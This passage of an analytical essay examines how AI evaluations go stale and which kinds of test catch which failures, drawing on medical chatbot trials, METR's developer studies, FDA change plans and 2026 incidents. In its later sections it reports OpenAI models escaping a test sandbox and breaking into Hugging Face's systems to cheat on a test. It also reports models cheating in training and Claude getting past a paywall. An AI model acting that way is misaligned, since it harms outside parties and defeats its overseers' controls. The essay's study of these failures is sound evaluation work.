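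OpenAI had released a new type of model before the researchers finished recruiting. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days after the trial's publication, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). It had also removed the model in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after they complained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which the trial had used, so other researchers could at least repeat the experiment.

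Data collection took less than eight weeks and publication took another 16 months, so making trials smaller would save less time than publishing them faster. The researchers had posted a preprint in April 2025, which shortened the delay for its readers.

Some findings should also last longer than others. GPT-4o's score on the ten cases is now mostly of historical interest, but people will probably keep leaving out symptoms when they describe an illness, whichever model they use.

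The two changes to GPT-5.2 Instant concerned its manner, and OpenAI described the later one as making replies "more measured and grounded in tone". When the model gives medical advice, a calmer reply might help a frightened user read to the end, or it might make an emergency sound less urgent. Testing the model on medical exam questions would not detect either effect.

### METR's two trials of programmers

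METR repeated a trial with newer tools and measured how the result changed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial, which gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers used the AI tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

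The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues warned that later models, or better ways of using the existing ones, could reverse the result.

The follow-up began in August 2025, and METR (2026) published the results the next February. Ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither speed-up is statistically significant, but there is stronger evidence of a change since the original trial, in which programmers took 19% more time with AI. If the two trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as big as the one between 19% more time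 and 18% less only about one time in 40. They weren't fully independent, since the same ten people took part in both.

METR considers the new data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

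Better tools thus made the old result outdated and the trial harder to repeat. Medical researchers could have the same trouble, because patients who depend on a chatbot may refuse to join a trial that could take it away. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger trial.

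Surveys are easier to run but less trustworthy. In one published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the programmers who had felt faster but worked more slowly.

### Approving changes in advance

If every update to a medical product needed a new trial, patients would be left using old software. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer applying to sell a device lists the changes it expects to make. For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will carry out and test the update, what result the update must achieve, and what new risks it might bring. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, once the FDA authorizes the plan,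 the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan exactly. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission for a significant change.

Suppose a company sells software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner, but to release the new version only if it still catches at least 92% of cases on each brand in a test on 2,000 unseen images. Detecting collapsed lungs too would be a new use, so the company should expect to apply again.

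If each version may be up to two percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule. The company should therefore also compare each version with the one that the FDA originally authorized. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 paper describes a similar approach, in which a company would retest a modified device on the same capabilities as before sale and use the original results as the baseline. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA applications, has long argued for less testing before sale and more afterwards.

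Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first change plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them. The plans suit a company that trains its own model and can predict what it will want to improve.

### When a supplier changes the model

A company that builds a device on somebody else's general-purpose model may not know when the next update will come or what it will change. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) restates an existing rule that a manufacturer using bought-in software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any device with an "unlocked" model, meaning one that keeps learning in use.

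Hall Render notes that a supplier's model can affect when a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If the supplier makes its model more cautious about drug doses, a diabetes product built on it might start refusing questions about insulin that it answered correctly in its trial. The supplier could reasonably consider the update a safety improvement, even though patients could no longer get answers they need from the product.

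In August 2026 the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. According to Arnold & Porter, it is considering a range of controls, from documentation in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorization before the change. It also asked about technical controls and contracts with suppliers. The FDA's proposed voluntary model files could include a supplier's commitments to give notice of updates.

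The simplest technical control is to build the device on a dated snapshot of the model and switch to the next one only after testing it. When the supplier retires a snapshot, the manufacturer has to finish testing the next one by the supplier's deadline, so its contract should guarantee enough notice.

Innolitics suggested in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. A large drop would show up immediately, but a small one is harder to detect. If a product normally gets 95% of cases right and the company tries 300 new cases each night, the score will vary by about 2.5 points in either direction by chance, so a real fall to 93% could go unnoticed for several nights. Repeating the same cases reduces this noise but reveals only changes that affect those cases.

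Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report updates. That would be adequate for changes the companies make themselves, but they may not have heard about changes made by their suppliers.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

Testing an update can be much cheaper than repeating the original trial, because the old version provides a comparison. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for testing updates that developers have chosen with the help of AI "judges", models that grade other models' output. Most of the design would suit any update.

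The company runs both versions on a sealed set of cases that nobody used in developing either. Assessors grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The company decides beforehand how good the new version has to be, and checks separately for harms and for patient groups that do worse. It also sets rules for returning to the old version if clinical performance falls short after release.

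Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 905. There are 40 cases that only the old version got right and 45 that only the new one did. The cases on which both succeeded or both failed say nothing about which is better, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference depends mainly on the other 85:

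(45 − 40) ÷ 1,000 ± 1.96 × √(45 + 40) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.5% ± 1.8%

The new version is at worst about 1.3 points less accurate. With a separate set of 1,000 cases for each version, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points. But the new version gets 40 cases wrong that the old version got right. If most of those involve babies, the company shouldn't release it for use with babies, even if its average accuracy is good.

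Abou Mrad and colleagues also explain why an AI judge shouldn't provide the only evidence. In one study they cite, a new prompt cut the rate of unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points, as scored by the judge, but cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. In an audit of software that writes clinical notes, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. A company that updates its judge and its product at the same time may therefore be unable to tell which update changed the score.

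Once developers use the results from sealed test cases to revise the product, those cases have become part of its development and no longer test it independently. A company that updates every month therefore needs a steady supply of new ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues would let a narrow, low-risk change go ahead after a blinded comparison, with monitoring during the rollout. For broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, they want a prospective study in normal use.

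OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025, after the new version began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but it had no specific test for flattery before release. A preset rule for reverting updates can help only if someone measures the behavior that goes wrong.

### Trials that allow the version to change

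Comparing versions extends an earlier trial's result to a new version, but researchers still need a trial to establish that the product helps patients. They could design that trial to allow for updates. They would randomly assign patients to the product or to usual care and record which version each patient used. A new version would replace the old one if it passed a sealed comparison.

Such a trial would answer a hospital's usual question, which is whether to buy a product that will keep changing. But if 5,000 patients use five versions, each version has only about 1,000 patients, too few to learn much about any one version. Researchers should also compare each version only with patients who received usual care in the same months. Otherwise, a version that arrived during a flu outbreak might look worse than it was.

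Another option is to test several products of one type, as the UK trial did on a small scale. People did badly with all three chatbots, which came from different companies, so the problem was unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o. This is better evidence about the chatbots of 2024 than a trial of one model would have been, but it can't establish that a later model with new abilities is the same type of product.

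Flu vaccines offer a partial precedent. Manufacturers change the strains nearly every year, but regulators don't require a new trial of whether each year's vaccine prevents illness, because the manufacturing process stays the same and they have decades of experience with it. An AI company might make a similar argument if it changed only the data in a small, specialized model, but it couldn't if it replaced the whole underlying model.

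### When to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities also apply only to the version tested. Outside testers often receive a model before the developer has finished it, and the developer may then change its training or safeguards. Testers who have only a few days can't also examine the released version. Even a 30-day window, the longest the US framework provides, would not solve this if the developer kept changing the model until the last day.

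A model can also become more dangerous without changing, as Booz Allen found when cheap additional software helped weaker models finish its hacking test. Slow experiments produce late results here too. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in 2026, using models from mid-2025.

Several developers have written rules for when to test again. Many of these rules refer to effective computing power, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method:

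- OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled.
- Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase, and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).
- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

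If a company's effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, it would reach a fourfold increase after about seven months, so Anthropic's two conditions would be met at about the same time. The elicitation condition is useful because it covers an unchanged model that people have learned to get more out of.

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 instead listed the kinds of change that call for an assessment, including new frontier models, changes such as releasing a model's weights, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI has to test an unexpectedly capable update to recognize it, so the framework relied on automated tests that the company could run often, with slower expert studies where needed. This is sensible as long as the automated tests are hard enough to detect further improvement.

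The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also says that companies that sign it should update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This fixed schedule is useful when nobody has noticed a reason to retest.

Rules that base retesting on a model's capabilities can miss changes in its safeguards. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also said it was working to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and overly cautious replies in ChatGPT. That is a reasonable goal, but such an update could also make the model more willing to answer dangerous questions without making it more capable. Refusal tests are fairly cheap, so developers should run them after every update, even if they repeat the expensive capability tests less often.

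### How findings go out of date

A finding that a product is reliable can stop being true after a very small update, even one that improves the average score, because reliability depends on details such as which questions the product refuses and whether it asks about a missing symptom. A hospital that relies on such a finding needs to compare versions quickly whenever the product changes, and to be able to keep using the old version if the new one is worse.

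A finding that a model poses little danger usually still holds after small updates, since a change such as a friendlier tone won't enable the model to break into a network. But the finding goes out of date as models and the tools around them improve. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on AISI's hardened network did not predict how GPT-6 Astra would do. A developer that reports low risk should therefore state which version it tested, with what tools and computing budget, and set a date after which nobody should rely on the result without a new test.

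Model updates make some bad results outdated sooner than others. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down was probably out of date within a year, so critics of current tools need newer evidence. A finding that a model can do something dangerous stays relevant much longer, especially if the weights are public, because people can keep the version that the testers warned about.

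## Whether each kind of test catches the other's failures

Even an up-to-date test can miss a failure it wasn't designed to find. Several AI failures from 2026 are documented in enough detail to examine which kind of test would have revealed them beforehand.

### Wrong answers about voting

About a week before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search results. Its founder, Gardner (2026), explains in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the testers took their questions word for word from Google's top search suggestions.

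In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The products failed to answer 32% of the questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

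Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, but tests of weapons knowledge and hacking don't check whether a model knows when voter registration closes in Nevada. A test of the intended use could check this with only a list of common questions and the current official rules. States United's *AI and Elections* says that deadlines, polling places and candidates differ between states, counties and precincts, and change with every election. Testers would have to update the answers and repeat the test each time.

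Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most people wanted information, such as how to register. The company also says its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources and misuse remained rare. Both statements could be true even if a third of the voting answers were wrong, because an answer can link to an official website and still give the wrong date.

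An outside test had found the problem months earlier. In May, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), published in late October, the Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't taking place. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply trusted election data, but the chatbots still made significant errors.

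The three tests used different questions, so their error rates can't be used to judge whether the chatbots improved. The tests do show that finding a failure is not enough to get it fixed. None of them measured how many voters missed a deadline, which would require a study of voters.

### Reassurance at the wrong moment

In the voting case, the hazard tests covered other subjects. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that measures meant to make a model safe can also cause it to fail at its job.

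The main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient describes a traumatic memory and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who interrupts to offer comfort can reinforce the habit of avoiding the memory.

BN and colleagues gave four models 250 moments from simulated therapy sessions. In one, a patient was reliving the seconds after a car crash. The reference answer, from a system trained on the treatment, only asked how distressed the patient felt. Qwen 3.5 instead told the patient to breathe slowly and remember that they were safe in the room. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and mentioned a crisis line. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency. Three of the models included the words "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies.

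These replies would probably score well on an ordinary safety test, since they are kind and contain nothing dangerous. A therapist who compared them with the treatment manual would see the mistake, so a test of the intended use should catch this failure if the graders know the treatment.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The replies were graded by three other AI models and no human clinicians, and the models disagreed badly. One gave an average score of 0.52 for appropriateness and another gave 0.90. The claim that performance collapses when a patient is at imminent risk is based on six cases, and the paper gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in those cases as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. BN and colleagues also didn't compare each model with a version that had no safety training, so they can't be sure the training caused the behavior. Sonnet 4.6 accounted for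 only 2 of the 274 badly timed mentions of crisis services, so safety-trained models can evidently avoid the mistake.

Another experiment used exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which patients learn to challenge unhelpful thoughts. When the researchers added a sentence about self-harm to 29 ordinary exercises, Sonnet 4.6 often did the exercise and then asked whether the patient was safe. The judges marked this as interference, and Sonnet's score for avoiding interference fell from 0.99 to 0.61, while Qwen's and Gemini's scores hardly changed. But many therapists would want to check on a patient who had just mentioned self-harm. A developer could easily raise Sonnet's score on this test by making it worse at noticing a real crisis, so developers should run both kinds of test on the same version whenever they change a safeguard.

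### Best attempts and worst attempts

Hazard tests also miss ordinary failures because of how they count success. Elicitation looks for a model's best performance, which is what matters to an attacker who can discard the failures. But a voter usually asks once and has to live with the answer. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each of *k* independent attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is:

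*p*^*k*

Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's easier network in 30% of attempts. At that rate, it would very probably succeed at least once in ten tries, but its chance of succeeding in all ten would be only about six in a million.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter score, which required a model to be right on four attempts at each of the four variants, 16 in all.

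If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models beat that figure because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on some attempts. Testers can find unstable answers by repeating a question, but they need more varied questions to find the consistent mistakes.

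GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in all 11 completed runs, yet its strict score on these easy questions was 83%. Nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. Models that score similarly on a single try can also differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Part of its shortfall came from refusing harmless questions, which it did in 1.6% of attempts.

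These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, which matters more for software that examines photographs than for a chatbot that answers questions about voting. The standard is also hard for people to meet. Individual volunteers got about 91% of the original questions right, so most of them would presumably make at least one mistake in 16 attempts.

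### OpenAI's models break into another company

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with lowered safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) that the models did this to cheat on the test.

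*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the incident as a combination of two problems. The models had the ability to break in, which capability tests measure, and they used it in a way OpenAI had not intended, which is a matter of propensity. A model can have either problem without the other.

There had been warnings about propensity. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had cheated together weeks earlier on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the behavior returned within days.

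It is unclear whether hazard testing succeeded here. The test revealed what the models could and would do, but only by harming another company. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the models might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol one level below "Critical", and the model later failed every completed run on AISI's hardened network. Its part in a real break-in is a good reason not to treat failure on a test like AISI's as proof of safety, although the stronger model may have carried out most of the break-in.

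Testing just before release would also have been too late for the unreleased model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside evaluators want to start testing during training. That could have let them see the earlier cheating, if OpenAI had shown them the records.

### Whether a trial of a coding assistant would have shown it

An ordinary trial of a coding assistant would almost certainly not have revealed that the models could do this. Nobody in METR's trials of programmers asked the AI to attack anything. A company running such a trial would leave the safeguards on and would have no reason to give the assistant a test whose answers were on another company's servers.

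A trial might have revealed the tendency to cheat, but only if cheating was fairly common. Suppose an assistant got around a restriction in one task in 1,000. A trial with 250 AI-assisted tasks would have about a 22% chance of including at least one case. Even then, the researchers might count that case as a success, because an assistant that gets around a restriction may well finish sooner.

Researchers could make a trial more likely to catch rule-breaking by including some tasks that nobody can complete within the rules, recording everything the assistant does, and counting violations separately from finished work. The trial would then be partly a test of propensity, and might have caught the kind of cheating OpenAI saw during training. Somebody would still have had to test the models' hacking ability to find out how far they could get into another company's network.

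### When unreliable agents do serious harm

The two camps' concerns overlap most for agents, which act on websites, files and accounts. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) report a fairly mild example in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. In *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*, Compton (2026) reports that Georgia officials said the data were publicly available and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system. So the harm seems to have been small, as it was with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But an agent that ignores a paywall might also ignore a restriction that protects medical records.

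Neither a hacking score nor a measure of average accuracy is a good guide to the risk from rare violations of important rules. Suppose a hospital runs ten agents that each take 200 actions a day, and an agent breaks an important rule once in 10,000 actions. The agents follow the rules 99.99% of the time, but the hospital can still expect a violation about every five days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the violations do, which could range from an email sent to the wrong colleague to the cancellation of a patient's insulin.

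*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Its safety measure combines how often the agent breaks its rules with how bad the consequences are. Larger models were generally more robust and safer but often less consistent, so a hospital can't assume that a more capable agent will behave the same way twice.

Trials of a product could also test how it handles misuse and unexpected use, but few seem to. BN and colleagues cite a review of studies in which clients used mental health chatbots. Only 18% of these had a procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm, and 16% screened for harmful replies. The tests that BN and colleagues propose would cover crises, long conversations and different groups of patients, but not deliberate attacks by criminals.

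A hospital could have real patients use a product normally while actors simulate a crisis, an abusive user or someone trying to obtain another patient's records. The actors should use the languages the hospital's patients speak. In one study that BN and colleagues cite, attempts to get past models' safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the prompts mixed languages. A hospital with many bilingual patients might discover this weakness by accident, but a developer that tests only in English would miss it.

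### Failures and tests compared

The table describes tests as researchers usually run them. An "agent test" is a simulation of realistic work in which testers record broken rules as well as finished tasks.

| Failure | Dangerous-capability test | Test or trial of the intended use | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated voting answers | Missed: covers other subjects | Caught: testers can check answers against official rules | Partly caught: only if a task depends on those rules |
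| Reassurance that interrupts therapy | Missed: the reply looks safe | Partly caught: appears in simulated sessions, but nobody has confirmed the harm in patients | Missed: the fault is in a conversation and breaks no access rule |
| Occasional mistakes on easy questions | Missed: one good attempt can be enough | Partly caught: finds common mistakes but has too few cases for rare ones | Partly caught: only if testers repeat each task many times |
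| Ability to break into a network | Caught: testers set this task, though a failure doesn't rule the ability out | Missed: honest users don't ask for it | Partly caught: appears only if a task gives the agent a reason to use it |
| Breaking out of a test to cheat | Partly caught: revealed in July, but only after a real break-in | Missed: tasks are usually solvable and safeguards are on | Partly caught: impossible tasks can reveal cheating |
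| Getting around a minor restriction | Partly caught: shows that the model can, not how often it will | Partly caught: only if somebody reads the logs | Caught: testers count violations, if they are common enough |
| Helping a novice make a pathogen | Partly caught: uplift trials have been too small to exclude a moderate effect | Missed: patients and programmers don't try | Missed: the work needs people and a laboratory |

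The voting row has the best support, because three organizations tested chatbots separately and all found errors. The therapy row depends mainly on one paper that used AI judges. The row on breaking out depends mostly on one incident and OpenAI's account of it. The agent column is partly a guess, because few tests of this kind have been published to compare with failures in real use.

These cases also can't be used to estimate what share of failures each kind of test would catch, since there are too few of them and they were chosen because something went wrong. Hindsight would bias the estimate too, because anyone who knows how a product failed can describe a test that would have found the fault. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by drawing incidents at random from a database and finding out which tests each product went through before it failed. Assessors who had not heard of the incidents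 would read the test plans and list the failures each plan would reveal, and the researchers would count how many of the actual failures were listed.
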